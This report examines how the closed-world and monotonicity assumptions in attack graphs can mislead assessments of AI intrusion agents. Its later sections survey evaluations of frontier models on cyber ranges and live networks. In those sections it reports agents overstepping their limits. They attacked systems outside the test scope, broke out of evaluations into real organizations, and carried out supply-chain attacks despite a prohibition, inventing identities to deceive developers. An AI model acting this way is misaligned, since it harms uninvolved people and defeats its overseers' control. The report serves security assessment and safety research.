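# Attack graphs and the steps they leave out: closed-world and monotonicity assumptions in assessing AI intrusion agents

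## What an attack graph is and what its verdict proves

An attack graph is a model of a computer network that shows how an intruder could combine separate attack steps to reach a target, such as a payroll database or administrator rights on a server. A vulnerability scanner lists each machine's weaknesses separately. An attack graph also includes the connections between machines, which often determine whether a weakness matters. For example, a flaw in a public web server is far more serious if that server can open files on an internal one. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) described an early version developed at Sandia National Laboratories. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) compares 70 named varieties.

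Network administrators use such graphs to choose what to patch first. An assessor can also use one to judge an AI agent, meaning a program in which a language model plans an intrusion and runs the tools to carry it out. The assessor relies on assumptions when concluding that the agent cannot reach the payroll database because the graph has no route to it, or that a capable agent can because a route exists. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that is neither stated in the model behind the graph nor derivable from it is false, so an unlisted attack step counts as impossible. Under monotonicity, no attack step makes another step unavailable, so an intruder never loses a privilege once gained.

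### Conditions and edges

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, illustrate the basic vocabulary with rcp, an old Unix command that copies files from one machine to another. The intruder works from one host (any machine on the network) and wants to place files on a second host, the victim. Four things must hold first:

- the rcp program is available on the intruder's host;
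- the victim trusts that host, because a configuration file on the victim lists it;
- the intruder has a shell, that is, a command line, on that host;
- the network connects the two hosts.

If all four hold, the intruder can copy arbitrary files to the victim, including programs for further attacks. These four requirements are the step's preconditions, and the ability to copy files is its postcondition.

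The preconditions come from different parts of the system. The shell is a privilege, something the intruder may do on a given host. The network link is a form of connectivity. The trust setting is a vulnerability in the broad sense used by Ammann and colleagues, which covers any fact about the system that helps an attack step or results from one. They group all three together as conditions that are either true or false. A step requires all of its preconditions to be true. If either of two sets of preconditions would be enough, the modeller writes two steps.

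An edge is one attack step as the graph represents it, together with its preconditions and postconditions. Wachter distinguishes between graphs where conditions are nodes and attack steps are the arrows between them, and graphs where the reverse is true. There are also graphs where each node stands for the state of the entire network. The choice affects size and legibility, but this report calls an attack step an edge even when it is drawn as a box.

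A general step such as "copy files by rcp" becomes a separate concrete edge for each suitable combination of hosts. In a worked example with three hosts, Ammann and colleagues count 60 conditions. Four general attack steps produce 30 concrete steps, of which only eight contribute to at least one minimal attack on the chosen goal, administrator rights on the innermost machine. The analysis leaves out conditions that no combination of steps can satisfy.

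### How facts and rules produce a graph

For all but small networks, a program has to generate the edges. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presents a generator whose design is still in use. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) uses MulVAL's reasoning engine to prepare attack paths for AI agents. MulVAL takes its input in Datalog, a simple logic language in which every statement is either a fact or an if-then rule.

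The fact base describes one particular network. A scanner on each host reports the known flaws it finds, the programs running there, and the privileges those programs have. A firewall management tool reports which machines may connect to which. The administrator manually enters who has accounts on which machines and where data is stored. The rule base describes attacks in general, and in 2005 it had 24 rules. Under one of them, an intruder can run code on a host if a program there listens on a network port the intruder can reach and has a flaw that can be exploited remotely to run code. The rule doesn't name a particular flaw, so a new security advisory adds facts without changing the rule base.

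The 2005 paper applies the rules to a simulated attack on a network with a web server, a file server and a group of workstations. The internet can reach the web server, whose software has a flaw of the right kind, so the rule just described gives the intruder control of that machine. The firewall lets the web server contact the file server, whose file-sharing service has a similar flaw, so the same rule applies again. The workstations run programs loaded from the file server. With full rights on the file server, the intruder can replace one of these programs with a malicious copy. Once a user starts it, the intruder controls the workstation and can read the confidential project plan on it. Each step derives a new fact from facts that the scanners recorded or that earlier rules produced.

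Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, turned these derivations into a graph. They changed the engine to log every successful application of a rule, and each log entry becomes an edge. An edge requires all of its preconditions, whereas a derived fact requires only one of the edges that lead to it. In their version of the example, the intruder can alter files on the file server through either the flaw in its service or a badly configured list of permitted clients. The graph includes both routes because the engine looks for every derivation instead of stopping at the first success.

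### Why an underivable step counts as impossible

Datalog rules yield only positive conclusions, so they can prove that an intruder gains control of the file server but not that the intruder fails to. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that in this kind of logic, nothing follows from a failure to prove something. The verdict "not reachable" therefore needs a further premise.

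*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gave that premise its standard form. It starts with a database of facts and rules and considers every elementary statement that the database's vocabulary allows about the individuals it names. If the database does not prove a statement, the statement's negation is added, and queries are then answered from the enlarged database. In Reiter's example, if an airline timetable has no entry for a flight with a given number between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that this flight does not connect them. Under the alternative, the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the matter unknown. For example, if a school's records list four teachers and their students, and someone asks which teachers do not teach student B, the closed-world answer is every teacher without an entry for B, while the open-world answer is an empty list because nothing in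 the records shows that any teacher does not teach B.

Reiter acknowledged that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", which he considered justified in most applications. It is justified for a flight timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist. But no one decides which attack steps exist in a network, so the analyst has to compile them from advisories, scans and experience, and the list will lack any step those sources miss.

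Reiter also showed that the closed-world assumption can make some consistent databases inconsistent, but never those whose clauses each contain at most one positive statement. Datalog attack rules have this form, so a false "not reachable" will never cause a contradiction inside the model. Finding the error requires evidence from the network itself.

MulVAL applies a similar default to its security policy, with the opposite effect. The policy lists which user may access which data and prohibits everything else. If the administrator forgets to list a permission, the tool reports a false violation, which somebody then investigates. A fact or rule missing from the tool's fact base or rule base produces no report, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

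### Two meanings of "monotonic"

Ammann and colleagues define monotonicity as the assumption that attackers never reduce their own options, so taking one step never rules out another. Under this assumption, a precondition stays satisfied once it has been satisfied, and no precondition may require that something be absent. Ou and colleagues adopt the same assumption in MulVAL, where a derived privilege remains true for the rest of the analysis and the order of steps does not matter. This simplification makes the analysis of large networks tractable. In real intrusions, however, attackers can lose access, because an attack may crash the service it came through or a defender may notice the intruder and lock the account. Ammann and colleagues state that they do not model the attacker being caught.

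Logicians use "monotonic" differently. They call a logic monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Datalog's positive conclusions are monotonic in this sense, because a newly recorded fact can add to what the intruder reaches but never take anything away. The closed-world verdict "not reachable" is not, since one new fact can change it to "reachable". The logician's sense concerns what happens to conclusions as the analyst learns more, while the attack-graph sense concerns events in a network over time. An analyst can therefore fully accept attack-graph monotonicity and still have to withdraw a "not reachable" verdict after learning a new fact.

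### Which way each assumption errs

A small invented network makes it possible to derive the direction of each error. It has six conditions: a connection to the web server, control of the web server, a password, a login on the file server, control of the backup server, and access to the payroll file. The intruder starts with only the connection. The graph contains five edges:

- the connection gives control of the web server, through a flaw in its software;
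- control of the web server gives the password, which lies in a file there;
- control of the web server and the password together give a login on the file server, since the firewall admits only the web server;
- a login on the file server gives access to the payroll file;
- control of the backup server also gives access to the payroll file, from a saved copy.

The algorithm that computes the verdict starts with the set of initial conditions, adds the postconditions of every edge whose preconditions are all in the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. The final set contains every condition except control of the backup server, which no edge produces.

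Suppose the real network differs from the graph in two ways. First, the backup server accepts connections from the internet and takes the same password, so the network has an edge that the graph lacks. Second, searching for the password crashes the web server, and the administrators rebuild it without the flaw, so the intruder permanently loses control of it. The table compares the graph's verdict with the true situation for each difference alone and for both together.

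| Condition | Graph | Extra edge only | Loss only | Extra edge and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login on the file server | reachable | reachable | not reachable | not reachable |
| Control of the backup server | not reachable | reachable | not reachable | reachable |
| Access to the payroll file | reachable | reachable | not reachable | reachable |

The missing edge makes the graph understate what the intruder can reach. In any graph, leaving out edges can shrink the set but never enlarge it, because whatever the procedure adds to the set with a given list of edges, it also adds when more edges are added to the list.

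Ignoring losses has the opposite effect. If the edges are complete, the computed set contains everything the intruder can ever hold, but it may also contain conditions, such as the login on the file server, that no real sequence of attack steps attains. The set includes everything the intruder holds at the start. If it includes everything the intruder holds before a step, it includes the step's preconditions, so the procedure has already added the step's postconditions. A loss only takes conditions away from the intruder, so it cannot add anything outside the set.

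The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. In the last column of the table, the graph overstates access to the file server and understates access to the backup server. Its verdict on the payroll file happens to be correct, but the route it gives does not work, so blocking that route would not have protected the file.

A verdict of "not reachable" is proof only if the edge set omits no real step that starts from conditions inside the computed set and produces one outside it. Other omissions do not affect this verdict, and neither do losses, since they only make the intruder's position worse. A verdict of "reachable" requires that every edge on at least one route be real, and that the steps of that route can be taken in some order without a loss breaking the chain. It does not require the edge set to be complete.

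Generated graphs do contain unrealistic edges. *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022) cites Kaynar's warning, in an earlier survey, that generators can produce unrealistic paths, for instance because they consider only whether one host can reach another and simplify the relations between applications. More recently, Stevanovic and Wachter generated graphs for 54 web-security exercises from the CyBench benchmark, each with a known solution. The graphs showed the target as reachable in all 54, but on average the paths covered only 53.7% of the kinds of flaw that the solution requires, and 83.9% of the paths had nothing to do with those kinds. Because the exercises are solvable, "reachable" was the right answer every time, but it often relied on edges that have no part in the solution.

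### Four kinds of unmodelled edge

An unmodelled edge is a step that works in the real system but is missing from the graph. There are four kinds, which differ in what would have prevented the omission.

When a fact is missing, the rule base already has the right rule, but nobody recorded the fact about this network that would trigger it. Failed scans are a common cause. Ou and colleagues tried their scanner on 33 machines around the world and ended the trial after 15 minutes, when 29 had replied. An analysis run at that moment would have treated the other four as having no flaws, because under the closed-world assumption any flaw not recorded is taken not to exist. Firewall data can also be incomplete, particularly on wireless networks, where the permitted connections change as users come and go.

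In the reverse case, the rule base has no rule for a step, although the step belongs to a publicly known kind and the scanner may have reported the flaw. MulVAL in 2005 had no rules for flaws that leak confidential information or let an intruder alter data, because the vulnerability database did not specify what would leak or change. Of 202 flaw definitions for Red Hat Linux, the rules could handle 169, or 84%. The other 33 could appear in the fact base, but no rule would use them. Some omissions combine both kinds. To detect overly permissive settings for sudo, a program that runs commands with another user's rights, the scanner must be able to read the settings file and the rule base needs a rule for how sudo behaves.

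A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw not yet known to the vendor or the public when an intruder uses it. No scanner can report it, so it is missing from the facts used to build the attack graph. Its effect may still be ordinary, such as code execution through a network service, and the existing rules would then handle it if it were added to those facts. An analyst can therefore add hypothetical flaws and count how many an attack needs, which is the idea behind the measure called k-zero day safety.

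Finally, an attack step may run through something outside the model's boundary. When Ou and colleagues analysed a real network with seven hundred users, they modelled the machines that the administrators managed and left out hundreds of machines belonging to users. The scan found four flaws on the managed workstations. One allowed a remote attack, and the administrators patched it. The other three were in the operating system's kernel and required a local account. Since only trusted users had accounts, the tool now reported no violation, and the paper concluded that the administrators could leave the kernel unpatched and avoid a reboot. That verdict holds only if no attacker takes over a trusted user's own computer and logs in from it. An outsider who did so could reach the three kernel flaws by a route that the model omits. Ou and colleagues recommend representing the user machines as a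 single host with many assumed vulnerabilities.

### New combinations of known steps

The unexpected chains of steps that draw attention to AI agents can still be paths in an attack graph. Any path in the graph represents an attack, as Phillips and Swiler put it, even one "cobbled together from many known attacks". The engine in Ou and colleagues' 2006 paper applies every rule to every set of facts that satisfies it, including facts that other rules have just produced. Its result therefore includes sequences of modelled edges that no person has thought of, even ones twelve edges long.

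An attack graph misses an ingenious chain only if the modeller left out a step, an effect of a step, or a precondition that a step could have used. Suppose an agent exploits a flaw that only leaks a file, finds a password in the file, and logs in elsewhere. The 2005 version of MulVAL would miss this chain because it had no rule that turned a leak into anything an intruder could use, not because the chain required creative planning. Once a rule records the password as an effect of the leak, and the facts include where the password works, the engine finds the chain without further help.

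Some conditions are hard to record in this form. The logical graphs of 2006 require the cause of every privilege to be expressible as a true-or-false formula over configuration facts. Ou and colleagues report that they never found this to be a problem, and they argue that misconfigurations are almost always the cause of attacks. Phillips and Swiler describe an attack that fits this form less well. The attacker waits until a legitimate user opens a remote session, disables the user's machine at that moment, and takes over the session. A configuration file can show that such sessions are possible, but the attack also depends on timing, which is a different kind of condition. A modeller who leaves the timing out treats the opportunity as permanent.

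A list of attack paths may omit routes that the graph contains. The number of distinct paths can grow exponentially even where the graph stays small, and Ou and colleagues saw this happen with MulVAL's earlier path generator on a network of 20 machines. Tools and reports therefore often show only a selection, such as the routes that take the least effort. If an agent takes an unlisted route, the assessor still has to check each step against the graph's edges before calling the route a discovery.

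### Three uses in assessing an AI agent

An assessor can use an attack graph to predict whether an agent will succeed. Phillips and Swiler gave each edge a weight, such as the probability that its step works. This weight depends on the network and on a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. An assessor could fill in that profile with an agent's measured skills instead of a novice's or an expert's. If the steps succeed independently, a route's probability of success is the product of its edges' probabilities. A standard shortest-path algorithm can then find the route most likely to succeed, using the negative logarithm of each probability as the edge's length. If the four steps to the payroll file through the file server in the invented network have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the route succeeds with probability of about 0.32.

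Under the closed-world assumption, every edge missing from the graph has a probability of zero. Suppose that the unrecorded login on the backup server works with probability 0.7 and the recovery of the saved copy with probability 0.9. The route through the backup server then succeeds with probability 0.45, so the prediction of 0.32 was already too low before the agent made its first move. If the weights are accurate and the agent never loses anything it has gained, the probability for the best modelled route is a lower bound on the agent's chance of success. Assessors who present it as an upper bound are assuming that the graph is complete.

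The graph can also serve as an answer key. The agent works on running machines, and the assessor compares its steps with the edges of the graph to see how much of a known route it completed. Under the closed-world assumption, a step that works but is missing from the graph gets no credit or counts as an error, so the score measures agreement with the modeller. Stevanovic and Wachter did not use their graphs as a key or test an agent's performance, but the graphs indicate how much this could matter. Only 28 of the 54 exercises (51.9%) had a graph that covered every kind of flaw in the solution. For the other 26, a key built from the graph would lack something that a correct solution uses. The graphs also contain many irrelevant paths, so an agent could get credit for steps that lead nowhere in practice.

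In the remaining use, the graph is itself the world in which the agent acts. Phillips and Swiler already proposed such a simulation: the attacker picks an edge, the program draws a random number to decide whether the step succeeds, and the attacker either moves on or backs up and tries something else. The closed-world assumption is true inside the simulation, since a step without an edge cannot occur. The agent's score therefore accurately measures how well it searches a given set of steps, but not whether it would find a step that nobody had listed. An agent can find unlisted steps only on running machines, for example in a cyber range (a purpose-built network on which attacks can be carried out and observed). Losses caused by the attacker's own actions are easier to include in a simulation. Phillips and Swiler let each node overwrite parts of the network's configuration, so that a connection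 the attacker has severed stays severed. A simulator without such a mechanism does not penalize an agent for crashing a server it still needs, so an agent that does well there may fail on a real network as soon as it makes such a mistake.

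## What AI agents have found outside the expected paths

The more often an agent finds working steps that nobody listed, the more the closed-world assumption misleads an assessor. Evidence on how often this happens comes from searches for flaws in single products, attacks on cyber ranges, tests in which agents went beyond their assigned targets, and penetration tests (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses) on networks in daily use.

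### Finding a flaw and finding a usable step

A flaw in a program's source code is only one precondition of an attack step. The network must also be running an affected version of the program, the intruder must be able to reach it, and no protection may stop the attack. The result must then help the intruder.

An intruder can also find a usable step without finding a flaw in any program. A password that works on two machines or a firewall that admits traffic it should block may be enough. An agent could therefore be excellent at analysing source code and poor at moving through a network, or the reverse. Tests of flaw-finding mainly measure an agent's ability to find zero-day vulnerabilities. An assessor needs results from a network of running machines to learn whether the agent can turn its discoveries into edges in an attack graph.

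### Zero-day vulnerabilities in single products

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a suitably equipped Astra can find previously unknown flaws and work out attacks on many well-protected systems without a human directing each step.

Two investigations of real products support this claim. Gooding summarizes OpenAI's setup for them in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model received a target, its source code, working builds, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work in parallel). Human experts supervised safety and checked the findings but were not allowed to suggest research ideas.

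In the browser investigation, Astra combined several zero-day vulnerabilities it had found into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web content from the rest of the machine. It first succeeded after 29 hours. The investigators then noticed that the build they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The flaws had been there from the start, but Astra needed this extra work to turn them into a step that would succeed on an ordinary user's machine.

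In the operating-system investigation, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened system within 12 hours and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes what each attack achieves, so each can be written as an edge in an attack graph. The browser attack requires the browser to open the intruder's file, and it lets the intruder run commands on the host. The operating-system attack requires an ordinary account and gives full administrative control. An edge like the second would matter in the seven-hundred-user network that Ou and colleagues analysed, where the administrators could leave three kernel flaws unpatched because only trusted users had accounts. Patching those flaws would not remove the edge if an intruder with an account could find new ones.

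Both attacks are unmodelled edges of the zero-day kind, and existing rules can represent their effects. OpenAI is withholding the product names while the products may still be unpatched, so outside researchers cannot yet repeat the work.

Irregular, a security lab, provides an independent check with a test called FrontierCyber. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the targets are current, off-the-shelf systems that keep their production defences and have no planted flaw or predefined path. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

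The table also lists results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test a different skill, turning known flaws into working attacks. Their scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Scoring rules differ between tests, so only scores in the same row can be safely compared.

| Test | Flaws involved | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | known | 78.5% | 100% |
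| ExploitGym | known | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | none supplied | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | none supplied | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | none supplied | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | none supplied | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Gooding reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This test therefore doesn't support OpenAI's claim about "many well-protected systems", although the two sets of targets differ and OpenAI's investigations may have given the model more help. An assessor can reasonably assume that an agent built on Astra will sometimes find a zero-day vulnerability in a common product, but the evidence that it can do so in the best-protected products still comes from OpenAI itself.

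The perfect score on ExploitBench is much weaker evidence about unlisted steps. The test supplies known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patches and debugging tools. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that. The examiners had not expected this route, but a graph with an up-to-date list of public flaws would have contained it. To reduce the influence of memory, OpenAI also built an internal test from flaws published after the model's training data ended. On that test, Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

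FrontierCyber is closer to real intrusion than a search through source code, because an attack has to work against a deployed product. But a product is only one part of a network. Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had clear weaknesses in orchestrating an operation and avoiding detection, and that it performed worse on tasks that required a long, coherent sequence of actions.

### Ranges with a planned route

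The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tests such sequences on cyber ranges. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

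These numbers measure progress along a route that the designers knew. In a later comparison of models, AISI described its ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities "arranged into sequential attack chains". AISI's account of the April runs gives how many of the 32 planned steps each model completed, but not whether any run left the planned route. The result shows that an agent can carry out a long series of known steps on running machines, but it is not evidence for or against the closed-world assumption. The same limit applies to tests such as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which uses attack trees to structure the paths it evaluates.

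Models did leave the planned route in other AISI tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined for this behaviour sometimes attempted a forbidden action or an unintended solution in its cyber tasks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these attempts may have failed, so the rate measures how often an agent looks beyond the expected path, not how often it finds a working step there.

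### A range without a planned route

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

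Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results that AISI published in December 2026. The agent started on a machine connected to the network, but had no login for the network. It was told only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

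An attack graph of Zero Energy based on the routes its designers knew would have shown no route to the research section, and all 23 completed Astra runs would have contradicted it. Not every run necessarily needed an unmodelled edge, since some of the routes may have combined known steps in new ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models identified attack paths "that we did not intentionally place for it to find", a description that can also fit paths made up entirely of familiar steps.

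One discovery certainly depended on a fact missing from the designers' picture of the network, which did not show that some protected internal services were within an intruder's reach. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a misconfigured router that let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. The models could then contact those services without first taking over the machines on the network's outer edge. The ordinary rule that an intruder can attack a service within reach would have covered what followed.

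Other steps may have required rules that a typical rule base lacks. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. This work drew on cryptography, communication protocols and operating system internals. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. The success rates do not show how many of the steps involved new combinations, missing rules or zero-day vulnerabilities. The machines also had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so some of the flaws may already have been public.

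The router fault weakens the result because it meant the models started from what AISI describes as "assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already broken in. The runs therefore do not show that the models could have passed the outer defences as designed. But the fault also strengthens the result by showing how easily an expert team can misjudge the connections in a network it has built itself. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version.

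The test also lacked several real-world obstacles. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team watched the network, and a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login credentials, was switched off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, but also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Despite these limits, Zero Energy is much stronger evidence of usable network steps than the browser and operating-system investigations, because in each successful run the model had to connect its discoveries into a complete intrusion.

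### Steps outside the boundary of the test

A supply-chain attack reaches a target through something it depends on, often other people's software. In a test that AISI published on 28 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model carried one through to the end in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Among other things, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and submitted malicious code to open-source projects. The test was simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

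This attack step falls outside the attack graph's boundary. Supply-chain attacks are publicly known, so a modeller could write a rule for them. But a graph of the assigned network would normally include only the network's own machines, not a software developer elsewhere.

In an earlier test, which Gooding describes from OpenAI's system card for the model, AISI gave Astra difficult challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra pursued attacks of this type in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. These rates are not comparable with the 29.2% because the settings differ. Within this test, the prohibition greatly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. An assessor who deletes an edge because the rules of the test forbid that step is therefore assuming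 that the agent will always obey.

The simulation limits what either test can establish. In the earlier one, other language models produced the response to every action the agent took, so whether a fake contributor won a developer's trust depended on a model's guess about how a developer would behave. Astra also often recognized that its environment might be simulated, and may have behaved differently because of it. These tests are good evidence that the agent will try steps beyond the assigned network, but weaker evidence that the steps would work.

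AISI has also seen such behaviour outside simulation. In an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, it told agents to compromise three connected ranges and named several systems as off limits. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, the other model named in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On its blog, AISI describes the actions as sustained and directed at real people and organizations, and says that Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack. CyberScoop reports that AISI had deliberately permitted internet access in this evaluation but had not anticipated how far the agents would go.

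In two other incidents that month, the test network had a connection that the evaluators had not accounted for. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and datasets, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cyber evaluations. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during its own evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had reported a similar but much smaller case, involving a misconfigured container interface, in its 2024 system card for the o1 model.

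Anthropic's case combines two kinds of omission. The evaluators were unaware of the open connection in the test environment, and the three organizations lay outside the boundary they had in mind. Drawing that boundary more carefully would not have been enough, because they did not know that anything crossed it. If an assessor built a graph from a test network's design documents, the graph would repeat any mistake in them, and the assessment would rest on the same false belief as the test's security.

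An attack graph can also omit a fact because it becomes true only after the modeller has finished. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used progress that a different model had made on the target, which saved time and money. A fact base compiled before the first attack would not have included what that attack left behind. When several agents take turns on the same range without a full reset, a later agent may succeed by a route that did not exist when the assessor drew the graph.

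### Tests on live networks

A network in daily use has no designer's list of correct steps, so researchers have to verify each finding separately. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 hosts. Ten professionals and several AI agents searched for weaknesses, starting with an ordinary student's permissions. The researchers and the university's IT staff checked the submissions, and participants ranked higher for findings that were more technically difficult or more severe.

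In ARTEMIS, the study's own agent system, a supervisor sends subagents to investigate promising targets in parallel. The better of its two configurations, which used several models as supervisors, ranked above nine of the ten professionals, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. The other configuration also submitted 11 findings, but only 6 were valid. These agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are considerably weaker than the models in the Zero Energy test.

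Six of the ten professionals found a weakness in a remote management server. An older server had the same weakness, but the professionals gave up on it because its encryption was outdated and modern browsers would not load its web page. Only ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, exploited the older server, and it did so in both configurations. An attack graph based on the professionals' findings would have included the rule for exploiting the weakness but not the fact that the older server had it.

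The agents also missed steps that people found easily. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run code on a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control tool. ARTEMIS, which struggled with graphical interfaces, reported only minor misconfigurations in the same tool and moved on. When the researchers later gave it hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it mainly struggled to recognize where a weakness might be, since it could usually carry out the attack once it knew. So if an agent fails to find an unlisted step in one test, that is poor evidence that it couldn't use the step if it came across it.

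Together the ten professionals found 49 different valid weaknesses. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. A graph built from any one tester's report would have lacked most of the 49, even though all ten testers examined the same network. Because their findings overlapped so little, the combined list was probably incomplete too.

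Most of the weaknesses the study describes were familiar kinds of missing fact, such as default or weak passwords, outdated management software, and a mail server that accepted messages without a login. Others were coding errors in the university's web applications. Such an error counts as a zero-day vulnerability if nobody has reported it before, although any experienced tester would recognize the kind. The term covers both a common mistake in a local web application and the browser attack that took Astra more than a day to develop.

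In July 2026, AISI described a smaller exercise on its own research platform. It asked several frontier models to look for misconfigurations, and one found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The model's search cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they considered it unintuitive and unlikely to be found in a routine review. They had probably missed facts about how the platform was configured, since they had no trouble understanding the steps.

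An agent's unexpected claims can also be wrong. ARTEMIS reported successful logins with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page. An assessor who adds every reported step to the graph without checking it will include edges for steps that do not work. The university test also favoured the agents, because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

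### How much depends on known weaknesses

Unlisted steps may matter less than these examples suggest, because much of what agents achieve still depends on known flaws and techniques. ExploitBench supplies the flaws, and "The Last Ones" has a planned route. In the university test, the agent systems other than ARTEMIS mostly submitted the kinds of weakness that an automated scanner reports. Even known flaws can be hard to combine. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RangeBench, a collection of ranges built from public vulnerabilities, in which 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that took over the first machine failed to complete the route. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) found that agents succeeded less often when the tests included AI defenders.

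Human attackers also rely heavily on familiar methods. Drawing on the 2025 annual reports of Verizon and the security company Mandiant, Lin and colleagues write that most real breaches come from stolen credentials, chained misconfigurations, phishing, and unpatched vulnerabilities. If AI agents behave like these attackers, a graph that covers the familiar methods should predict most of what they do. On this view, an assessor would do better to record known weaknesses thoroughly than to speculate about unknown ones.

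The argument is strongest against an excessive focus on zero-day vulnerabilities, but even there it is incomplete. The list of methods gives no percentages, so it does not show how rare zero-day attacks are. It also describes attackers for whom discovering a new flaw was usually slow and expensive. Astra's operating-system attack took less than 12 hours, and if such work becomes cheap, past intrusions will be a poor guide to how often agents choose it.

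An attack graph can omit a step even when the method is well known. Of the four methods on the list, exploiting an unpatched vulnerability is the easiest to model, because a scanner can report the flaw and a general rule can apply to it. A stolen password enters the graph only if somebody records where it works. A chain of misconfigurations enters only if each setting is recorded, and phishing depends on people, whom many network models leave out. Evidence that real intrusions use known techniques therefore does little to support the closed-world assumption, which requires the graph to contain the particular steps available in the network being assessed.

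How much the omissions matter depends on the agent. If an attack graph wrongly marks a target as unreachable for an agent at the level of ARTEMIS, the most likely reason is an unrecorded password, setting or connection, and better records would correct many of these errors. With a model like Astra, even a perfect inventory of the network would leave out the flaws that the agent can discover itself.

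## Checking whether gained privileges can be treated as permanent

Even an attack graph that contains every real step can show an agent as having access it has since lost, because the monotonicity assumption makes every gain permanent. The version of the assumption that Ammann and colleagues use also does not allow negated preconditions, so a step can require that a service is running but not that it has stopped.

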